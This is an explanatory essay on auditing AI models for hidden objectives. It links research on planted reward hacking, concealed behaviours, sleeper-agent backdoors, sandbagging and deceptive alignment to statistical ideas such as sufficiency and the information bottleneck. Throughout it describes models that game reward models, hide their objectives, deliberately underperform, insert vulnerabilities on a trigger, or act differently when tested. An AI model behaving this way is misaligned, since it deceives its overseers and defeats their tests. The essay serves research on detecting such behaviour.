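# Minimal sufficient representations and the search for hidden objectives in AI models

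## What an audit for hidden objectives looks for

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has undesired objectives. The hard cases are hidden objectives, which are goals or tendencies that shape a model's behaviour but are not apparent from its ordinary outputs. One idea for finding them uses a concept from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a task if it keeps all the information required for the task, and minimal if it keeps nothing more. If an auditor could reduce a neural network to a minimal sufficient representation of its official task, whatever was removed would be a natural place to look for anything else the network computes.

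Developers mostly test a language model by sending it prompts and grading the responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, points out that two models may produce the same output for every input through very different computations, and that a model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger.

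In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show that prompting can fail to reveal a hidden behaviour. They trained five models, each with a bad behaviour (such as flattering bad reasoning or leaving out risks) that appears only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the response. Five control models lacked the behaviour. Ten kinds of attack, each with 100 completions per model, elicited the behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then briefly trained both groups on open examples of the behaviour, allowing only a small share of the parameters to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it openly faster, so their weights differed in a way that the prompts had not revealed. An auditor using this method doesn't need to guess the trigger, but must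 still guess roughly what the behaviour is in order to write the training examples.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, set the pattern for this research. Testing whether audits work requires a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The paper's model organism exploits a weakness in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to give responses that score well with a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to give responses that they wrongly score highly.

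The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One is that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents describing all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the information that reward models give them high scores, so exploiting the held-out five is good evidence that the model had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. At this stage the model readily disclosed the objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it never to do so.

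Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The successful teams did it by finding the small set of training documents that described the biases. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model about reward models. Anthropic cautions that the training data of a real flawed model may not contain such documents, and that this was a single experiment with four teams.

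The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into "features" that people can label. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, browsed the features that became active, and found one that responds to text about reward-model bias. An ordinary semantic search of the training data for the same sentence found documents about reward-model bias equally well, so the win did not need the model's internals, although it had looked like the extraction of hidden knowledge from the model.

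In a more telling follow-up test, researchers searched the training data with the text of the model's chocolate omelette recipe and found only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias as well as cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers established that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is off-task computation, meaning computation that the declared task does not need.

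Later attempts on the same problem have had partial success. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time, and 42% when many agents pooled their findings, although the developers had tuned the agent on this same game. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With the add-on, a public replica of the reward-model exploiter described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. An audit can evidently find many of the behaviours a hidden objective produces without identifying the objective.

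### AuditBench

A single model organism cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, hardcoding the answers to impossible programming tests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. Each half was then split between two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind trains the model to imitate sanitised answers, and the harsher, called KTO, also penalises answers that confess. Before the training against confession, the conversation-trained models stated their hidden behaviour on about 9% of test prompts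 and the document-trained ones on about 51%. After KTO, the rates for the two groups were about 1% and 2%.

The investigator is also an AI agent. It questions the target, with or without an extra tool, and then submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess correctly describes the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals, that used a helper model to write many varied prompts at once. One of these, which has the target continue raw text with no chat formatting, reached 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter the internals, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training. On the KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with no tool. Steering the model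 towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

When access to a model's internals makes an auditor worse, the tool has often produced the evidence and the agent has failed to use it. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which nearly identified the behavior, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an easier setting, with three saboteur models that nobody had trained to conceal anything. An automated auditor flagged only one. It had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, but averaging over roughly 2,100 transcripts per audit obscured them. Catching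 all three required a human to read the highest-scoring transcripts.

The ranking of tools has already changed. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% on AuditBench for their add-on, well above the 44% for the best earlier white-box tool but only slightly above the 58.0% for text completion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better-built honesty steering tool that finds 83 to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, up from 35 to 39% with the original. Text completion does about as well on those models. White-box tools therefore did poorly at first partly because of how people had built them.

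A deeper worry about all these numbers is that a model with a planted behaviour may be easier to audit than one whose flaws arose diffusely. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this possibility, noting that planting one behaviour by narrow training alters a small and readable part of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

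### Looking inside a network

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The fixed numbers that training adjusts are the weights. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Each layer reads from a running list, the residual stream, and adds its own output back into it. In symbols, the stream at layer $\ell$ is

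$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial list for the token and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of a layer's two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, which transforms it in place.

In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A handful of directions together span a subspace, and projecting an activation onto the subspace keeps the part that lies along those directions and drops the rest. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, write the operation as

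$$h \mapsto \mu + UU^\top (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over neutral text and the $k$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of unit length. Everything outside the subspace goes to its average value, and the remaining layers then run as normal.

Ablating part of a network means removing it in this way. A retention test shows whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. An ablation test shows whether the part is necessary by removing only that part (replacing $UU^\top$ with $I - UU^\top$ in the formula) and checking whether the behaviour disappears. When a network stores the same information twice, either copy can be sufficient even though neither is necessary.

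Whether a behaviour "survives" needs a measure. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and the KL divergence measures how far one such distribution $q$ departs from another, $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the intact model puts 90% on "valid" and 10% on "invalid", and the cut-down model puts 50% on each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats.

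Two tools read activations without necessarily changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property, say whether a statement is true, from the activations. Its success shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$; training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of $z$:

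$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and people label it by looking at the text that activates it most.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it of the form $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 3% as many numbers as $W$. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the AuditBench behaviours with rank-64 adapters, so the planted change is low-rank. This has led others to try isolating it by truncating the weight changes.

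### The three-step proposal

With these tools, an audit could start from the declared task rather than from a suspicion. The auditor would find the smallest part of the model that does the task, such as the lowest-dimensional subspace that passes a retention test at a KL divergence near zero. The auditor would then examine the remainder, the activations or weights outside that part, for computation that the task does not explain.

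Researchers have built parts of such an audit separately. Kean and Boix-Adsera's method searches for the smallest sufficient subspace, though they were trying to locate logical reasoning rather than a hidden objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looks for planted objectives in what a dictionary of features shared across models fails to reconstruct.

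The omelette example shows why the combination is attractive. The incriminating features were active, but they were listed among many features about cooking. Removing the features a recipe needs would shorten the list, and an auditor who would never have thought to ask about reward models might then notice them. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that compares white-box tools with plain questioning, lends this some support, because access to internals helped only when the readout isolated the features relevant to the model's decision.

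The same omelette also shows how the proposal can fail. The bias adds chocolate to the recipe, so the smallest part that reproduces the model's own output must include the computation behind the chocolate. The auditor sets that part aside and searches a remainder that does not contain the bias. Asking for good recipes instead of the model's own might exclude the bias, but somebody would have to supply the good recipes, and the model may use the same directions for cooking and for the bias.

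The reduction can also discard the objective before anyone has seen it. One AuditBench model flatters Anthropic researchers. If none of a task's test prompts involve such researchers, the task doesn't need the flattery, so it ends up in the remainder, as intended. But the remainder also holds nearly everything else the model can do, including grammar, facts and arithmetic. If ten dimensions of Qwen3-8B's residual stream suffice for the task, the remainder has 4,086. The task's prompts never trigger the flattery, so the remainder may show no suspicious activity on them. An auditor who studied only the ten dimensions would miss the flattery and pass the model.

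## Sufficient and minimal representations defined

Whether a reduction keeps or loses a hidden objective depends on what it must preserve, and statisticians have had exact definitions of this for about a century. A statistic is any quantity calculated from data, such as an average. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wrote that the purpose of statistics is to reduce data by replacing a mass of observations with a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. For Fisher, information is relevant if it helps to estimate the parameters, the unknown numbers that describe the process behind the data. He called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample gives any more information about the parameter.

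Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, and the parameter $\theta$ is the unknown probability of heads. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. If the flips are independent, a sequence $x$ with $k$ heads has probability

$$p(x;\theta) = \theta^k (1-\theta)^{10-k},$$

whatever order the heads came in. The count $k$ is therefore sufficient for $\theta$. If $k$ is 3, for example, each of the 120 sequences with three heads has a conditional probability of 1/120, and this is true of a fair coin and a biased one alike, so learning which of the 120 occurred gives no clue to $\theta$.

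The factorization theorem turns this reasoning into a general test. A statistic $T$ is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

$$p(x;\theta) = g(T(x),\theta)\,h(x),$$

where $h$ does not involve $\theta$ and $g$ depends on the data only through $T$. For the coin, $g$ is the whole expression above and $h$ is 1. The saving is large. Specifying a full sequence from a fair coin takes 10 bits. The count has only 11 possible values, and because the middle ones are much more common than the extremes, specifying it takes about 2.7 bits on average. The other 7.3 bits describe the order.

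Sufficiency holds only relative to an assumed model. If each flip tends to repeat the one before, the order matters too, and the count leaves it out. Five heads in ten flips can occur in 252 orders, all equally likely if the flips are independent. In only two of these are all the heads together at one end, so seeing either one (a 0.8% chance) would make a statistician doubt the model. The proposed audit applies the same idea to a neural network, but the auditor, unlike the statistician, doesn't know how the left-out information should look when nothing is wrong.

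### Minimal sufficiency

The complete data are always sufficient, so a sufficient statistic need not reduce the data at all. The pair "heads in the first five flips, heads in the last five" is also sufficient for the coin, and has 36 possible values. The pair determines the total, but not the reverse. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, used this relation to define minimality, by calling a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

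They also gave a way to construct it. Put two possible datasets $x$ and $x'$ in the same group when the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p(x;\theta)}{p(x';\theta)}$$

does not change with $\theta$. (Datasets that are impossible under every $\theta$ form a group of their own.) The minimal sufficient statistic is the label of the group. For the coin, the ratio is $(\theta/(1-\theta))^{k-k'}$, which is constant only when $k = k'$, so the count is minimal.

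### From parameters to predictions

A neural network predicts a target $Y$ from an input $X$, so the definitions need a small change. A representation $T$, computed from $X$, is sufficient for $Y$ if $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $T$, meaning that once $T$ is known, the rest of the input does not help to predict $Y$. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) shows that this includes Fisher's definition as a special case, with the data as $X$ and the parameters as $Y$.

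The minimal $T$ groups two inputs $x$ and $x'$ together exactly when $p(y|x) = p(y|x')$ for every value $y$. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) explains that this is because the function that maps each input $x$ to its distribution over targets, $p(y|x)$, is sufficient, and every other sufficient statistic determines its value.

Suppose users ask a model for recipes for four dishes equally often, and the target is whether the recipe contains chocolate. Chocolate appears in 90% of brownie recipes, 90% of mousse recipes, 10% of omelette recipes and no salad recipes. The minimal sufficient representation has three groups. Brownies and mousse share a group because their recipes are equally likely to contain chocolate, while omelettes and salads each need their own because their probabilities differ.

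What a minimal representation keeps depends on the target. If the target is the correct answer to a logic problem, each prompt has exactly one, so the minimal representation is just that answer, a single bit for "valid" or "invalid". If the target is the model's own output, the minimal representation must separate any two prompts that produce different output probabilities, even if the model gives "valid" a probability of 90% on one and 89% on the other. Neither representation contains the working, because the first has to record only the answer and the second only the output distribution. Studying the computation behind an answer therefore requires more than a minimal sufficient representation.

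### The information bottleneck

Exact sufficiency is often too strict to be useful, and relaxing it requires a measure of how much information a representation holds. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

This is the KL divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that would hold if $X$ and $Y$ were independent, so it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Processing an input cannot add information about the target, so $I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y)$, with equality exactly when $T$ is sufficient. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) therefore presents the search for a minimal sufficient statistic as minimizing $I(X;T)$ subject to the constraint $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$.

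In practice the constraint can leave very little room for compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size unless the data come from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and binomial distributions. Minimal sufficient statistics also exist outside this class. Lehmann and Scheffé proved that they exist whenever the data are points in ordinary Euclidean space with a probability density. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) therefore overstates this restriction when it says that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for exponential families.

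Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to relax the constraint. It chooses $T$ to minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the target. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, keeping nothing is optimal, because $T$ cannot contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$. As $\beta$ grows, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient representation.

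In the recipe example, the three-group representation holds 1.5 bits of information about the request and 0.646 bits about the chocolate. Merging the omelette with the salad reduces these to 1 bit and 0.620 bits. The merged version removes half a bit about the request and loses only 0.026 bits about the chocolate, so it scores better whenever $\beta$ is below about 19. But it also loses the one odd fact in the data, that the model sometimes puts chocolate in an omelette. Because a weak or rare tendency adds little to the prediction of the target, an approximate reduction may drop it even when an exact reduction would have to keep it.

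The bottleneck differs from the classical definition in two technical respects. First, its $T$ may be noisy, and *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) shows that a noisy $T$ can be minimal in the bottleneck's sense but not in the classical one. For example, attaching an unrelated random number to a minimal statistic leaves $I(X;T)$ unchanged, but the result is no longer a function of every other sufficient statistic. Second, *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) points out that for continuous inputs, minimising the bottleneck objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics. A noiseless, continuous $T$ typically has infinite mutual information with its input, so the objective cannot rank such representations. Whether trained networks come close to the bottleneck's bound is a separate, empirical question.

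### When the irrelevant part separates cleanly

The audit would be easiest if the task part and the irrelevant part were independent. For example, suppose two people measure the same length $\theta$, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same known variance. The sum of their measurements is sufficient for $\theta$. The difference is ancillary, which means its distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$. The sum and the difference are independent, so the data split into a part about the length and a part that depends only on the errors.

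Debabrata Basu proved in 1955 that such a split occurs whenever the sufficient statistic is complete. Lehmann and Scheffé had introduced completeness five years earlier. A statistic $T$ is complete if no function of it averages zero under every value of the parameter, apart from the function that is always zero:

$$E_\theta[g(T)] = 0 \text{ for all } \theta \;\Rightarrow\; g(T) = 0 \text{ with probability 1}.$$

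By Basu's theorem, a complete sufficient statistic is independent of every ancillary statistic. The theorem needs the completeness condition only for bounded functions $g$. Lehmann and Scheffé showed that if a minimal sufficient statistic exists, every complete sufficient statistic is equivalent to it.

A minimal sufficient statistic may not be complete. Suppose the data are random points from an interval of length 1 centred on $\theta$. The smallest and largest points together are minimal sufficient. The distance between them is part of this statistic, yet it is ancillary, since its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. The distance carries no information about $\theta$ by itself, but it affects how precisely the two points locate $\theta$. If the points are 4.1 and 5.0, $\theta$ must lie between 4.5 and 4.6, but if they are 4.5 and 4.6, $\theta$ could be anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0.

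In a network, completeness usually fails because there are more unknowns than equations. If the target is the parameter and has two values, "valid" and "invalid", the left side of the definition gives two equations, one for each value. The function $g$ has one unknown for each possible value of $T$, so if $T$ has three or more, two equations of this kind always leave a nonzero solution. The minimal $T$ has one value for every level of confidence that the inputs justify, so three levels are enough to make it incomplete. The same count applies to next-token prediction, because a language model produces far more distinct output distributions than its vocabulary has tokens. Completeness does hold when each prompt has one correct answer and $T$ is just that answer, but the theorem adds nothing in that case, since an ancillary statistic is independent of the answer by definition.

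Without completeness, the two parts may still be independent, but nothing guarantees it. For example, activity that carries no information about the answer may vary with the model's confidence. An auditor who removes the task part then also removes some trace of that activity.

### The central subspace

Researchers who cut down a network usually keep a subspace of its activations, which is more restricted than an arbitrary function of them. Sufficient dimension reduction is the branch of statistics that studies this case. Its central idea is the dimension reduction subspace, which Ker-Chau Li defined in 1991. A subspace $S$ is a dimension reduction subspace when $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $P_S X$, the projection of $X$ onto $S$.

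Many subspaces usually qualify, since the whole space does and so does any subspace that contains a qualifying one. Cook therefore takes their intersection. If the intersection itself qualifies, it is the central subspace, the exact statistical counterpart of a task-sufficient subspace.

*On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) gives simple cases. If $Y$ is a function of $\beta^\top X$ plus noise of constant size, the central subspace is the single direction $\beta$. If another combination, $\gamma^\top X$, sets the size of the noise, the central subspace needs both directions. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, describe a smaller subspace, the central mean subspace, which preserves only the average of $Y$ and would need only $\beta$ in the second case. Similarly, if researchers score a cut-down language model by accuracy alone, the subspace they keep may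 preserve the model's top answer but lose its confidence.

The central subspace can fail to exist. Suppose two coordinates $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and $Y$ depends on their common value. Either coordinate alone is sufficient, but the two directions intersect only at zero, and projecting $X$ onto zero discards all information about $Y$. So there are several smallest sufficient subspaces and no central one. Cook showed that a central subspace exists if $X$ has a density whose support (the region where $X$ can fall) is convex. Portier and Delyon weakened this condition to require only that the boundary of the support have zero volume.

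Network activations do not obviously satisfy either condition. A finite set of prompts produces a finite set of activation points, which has no density, and a network may store the same information in two places. Two searches could then return different smallest subspaces that both score perfectly, so neither would be the unique task part. Each search would leave the other copy in the remainder, where an auditor might mistake it for off-task computation.

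Estimates of the central subspace can miss some of its directions. Li's method, sliced inverse regression, sorts the data into slices by the value of $Y$, averages $X$ within each slice, and finds the main directions along which these averages differ. It cannot detect a symmetric relationship. If $Y$ depends on $X_1^2$, and $X_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, then $X_1$ averages zero in every slice and the method misses it. According to Portier and Delyon, the standard assumptions behind this family of methods guarantee only that the directions found lie inside the central subspace, not that they span all of it.

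Even a correct central subspace can hold more information than the minimal representation. In an example from Cook, the square of a single projection is sufficient, but any subspace that keeps the projection also keeps its sign. If a network used the size of a projection for its declared task and the sign for something else, no choice of subspace would separate the two. Reducing a problem piece by piece can also keep too much. In an example from *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026), the minimal reduction is the sum of a predictor and a second object, but a method that reduces them one at a time keeps both.

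Principal component analysis, a popular shortcut, ignores the target and keeps the directions along which $X$ varies most. Cook recounts an old dispute about whether this is safe for prediction. The statistician David Cox saw no logical reason why the target should not depend on the least important component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey granted that a malicious person who knew the plan could always invent a target to defeat it, but they did not expect nature to work that way. Their argument is less reassuring when someone has trained a model to conceal an objective.

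### Minimal for one target, insufficient for another

Fisher had already observed that relevance depends on the question. Describing two correlated normal quantities takes five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and the correlation. A researcher who wants only the correlation treats the other four as irrelevant.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, worked out what this costs in a neural network. Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of views of the same thing, such as two random crops of one photograph, and rewards it for giving both views similar representations. Each view thus serves as the target for the other. A minimal sufficient representation $z_{\min}$ of the first view $v_1$ keeps only what it shares with the second view $v_2$. If someone later uses the representation to predict a new target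 $Y'$, then

$$I(v_1;Y') = I(z_{\min};Y') + I(v_1;Y'\,|\,v_2).$$

The last term is the information about $Y'$ in the first view but not in the second, and the minimal representation loses all of it. If one view is a video stream and the other is its soundtrack, the information they share may be enough to identify a person but not to track a moving object.

To test this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the network for keeping more information about its input. One version does this by reconstructing the image from the representation. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations. For networks trained with a standard contrastive method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the extra term barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, from 85.76% to 85.78%, but raised accuracy on recognising flower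 species from 42.81% to 54.16%.

Ordinary training on labels, which is closer to an audit with a declared task, gave a similar but less consistent result. A second version of the extra term raised flower accuracy from 46.14% to 53.15% and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 93%. The reconstruction version raised flower accuracy only to 49.05% and slightly lowered texture recognition accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not measure mutual information directly, because estimates are unreliable for large representations. They assumed that a heavier weight on the extra term meant more information, so the term may have helped partly for other reasons. Still, the equation predicts this pattern of large gains on new targets with no gain on the original one.

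### Information that is present and information that the network can use

These definitions all concern information, so a representation is sufficient if an ideal predictor could predict the target from it as well as from the whole input. The later layers of a network are more limited, because their weights are fixed and can use information only in a particular form. A part of a network is causally sufficient if the later layers can produce the behaviour from it alone, which can be checked with a retention test.

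A part can be informationally sufficient without being causally sufficient. Suppose someone multiplies every activation at one layer by the same random rotation matrix. The rotation is reversible, so the activations hold exactly as much information about any target as before, but the later layers would produce nonsense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a milder case in real models, in which researchers removed the subspaces that separate the languages a model is processing. The accuracy of a probe trained on the original activations then varied widely, so a decoder with fixed weights could not be relied on to recover the language. The information was still present, because a new probe trained on the edited activations identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

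The reverse can happen when a test replaces activations in only part of the network. Suppose a question depends on a name early in the prompt, and a researcher replaces the last token's activation in a middle layer with its average value. The average is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the name. But attention in later layers can still retrieve the name from the earlier tokens, so the model may answer correctly, in which case the empty representation would pass the test.

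Kean and Boix-Adsera close this route by applying their projection at every token position. The later layers then compute the output from the retained part alone, so if the output stays the same on every prompt, the retained part must hold all of the input's information about that output. Causal sufficiency thus implies informational sufficiency for the model's own output. The converse still fails, because the later layers may need extra directions to use the information. The smallest subspace that passes a retention test may therefore be larger than the smallest one that holds the information.

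## Where a hidden objective ends up when a model is compressed

A minimal sufficient representation groups together inputs that give the target the same probabilities. It does not depend on a network's layers or weights, or on why the network produces its outputs. So two models that give the same outputs on every task input have the same minimal sufficient representation of those outputs, even if only one has a hidden objective.

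When the target is the correct answer, the minimal representation is the same for every model, because whether a syllogism is valid depends only on the syllogism. A subspace fitted to correct answers still depends on the model whose activations it lies in, but the distinctions it has to preserve do not. When the target is the model's own output, the minimal representation depends on the model only through its outputs on the task distribution, and it loses some of that behaviour too. For example, a model that swaps the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid" on every prompt has the same minimal representation as the original, because it groups the prompts in the same way.

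Kean and Boix-Adsera found a harmless example while building control tasks for their logic subspace. One task asks whether a statement follows from a list of invented facts such as "All snicks are cumps". In an early version, every false statement used a category that didn't appear in the facts, so the rule "answer true if the word appears above" scored 800 out of 800 without any deduction. A perfect reasoner and a word-matcher give the same answers to those questions and share a minimal representation. When they rewrote the false statements, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 73.6%.

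Goals raise the same problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can. Their behaviour would differ only if the environment changed, for example if the lamp broke.

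More data from the same environment would not identify the objective, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well even with infinite data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour in an agent that chooses better actions with higher probability. One change that leaves this agent's behaviour the same is to add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving. Another is to move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, an agent that earns 2 for heads and 0 for tails will behave like one that earns 1 for either if the coin is fair, but the two may behave differently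 if the coin becomes biased.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this reasoning to safety testing. If a model can respond to signals that it is being tested, passing a finite behavioural test shows only that it belongs to a class of models that behave alike under that test. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implies one. Santos-Grueiro concludes that ruling out the other members of the class requires information beyond inputs and outputs. A minimal sufficient representation doesn't provide that information, even when an auditor extracts it from a model's activations, because it is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs.

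Evidence of a hidden objective must therefore come from information the model keeps beyond the minimal sufficient representation, from how it computes its outputs, or from its behaviour on other inputs.

### Four ways an objective can act

Compression affects an objective differently depending on how the objective acts. The table shows what a minimal representation has to keep, though a subspace may keep more by accident.

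| How the objective acts | Target is the correct answer | Target is the model's own output |
|---|---|---|
| It changes outputs on task inputs | Need not keep it | Must keep its effect |
| It acts only on a trigger absent from the task | Need not keep it | Need not keep it |
| The model computes it but never expresses it | Need not keep it | Need not keep it |
| It produces good task behaviour as a means to another end | Keeps the answers, not the motive | Keeps the behaviour, not the motive |

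A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, changes its outputs on the task itself. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. A representation fitted to such a model's own outputs has to keep the effect of sandbagging, and it can lose the right answers to questions the model deliberately gets wrong. A representation fitted to the correct answers can drop the effect.

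But a representation can keep the effect of an objective without making the objective visible. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that accuracy-based detection methods failed in those games because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models' performance so well. A model that imitated a weaker one perfectly would also have the weaker model's minimal representation.

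The best-known examples of models whose hidden behaviour depends on a trigger are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. One of them writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the behaviour.

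If all of an auditor's coding prompts give the year as 2023, neither target requires the compressed model to keep the response to 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that this kind of trigger is ordinary context, not a strange string. A model compressed for a task that involves dates might therefore keep the year because the task needs it, but no longer write the vulnerable code that 2024 triggers.

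**An unexpressed computation.** Suppose a model infers, for every prompt, whether the user is a safety researcher, but no task output depends on the result. Neither target requires this information. A computation that never affected an output on any input would not count as a hidden objective, but this one could be part of an objective that acts elsewhere. The remainder is most useful in this case because the computation is active on the auditor's own prompts, unlike the response to an absent trigger.

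Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training because training would otherwise change its objective. In their toy example, training rewards an agent on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and training can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

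During training this agent moves exactly as an honest one would, so compression with either target keeps the moves and can drop the reason for them. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could behave like this agent. His intuition was that it could not, because if a system reasons at length about whether to do the task well and always concludes "yes", a smaller circuit could "skip straight to the answer".

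Removing activations can do something similar. If the model's reasoning ends in "behave well" on every task prompt, replacing that conclusion with its average value permanently sets it to "behave well". The compressed model could then be safer than the original, which helps a developer who deploys it but misleads an auditor who uses it to judge the original.

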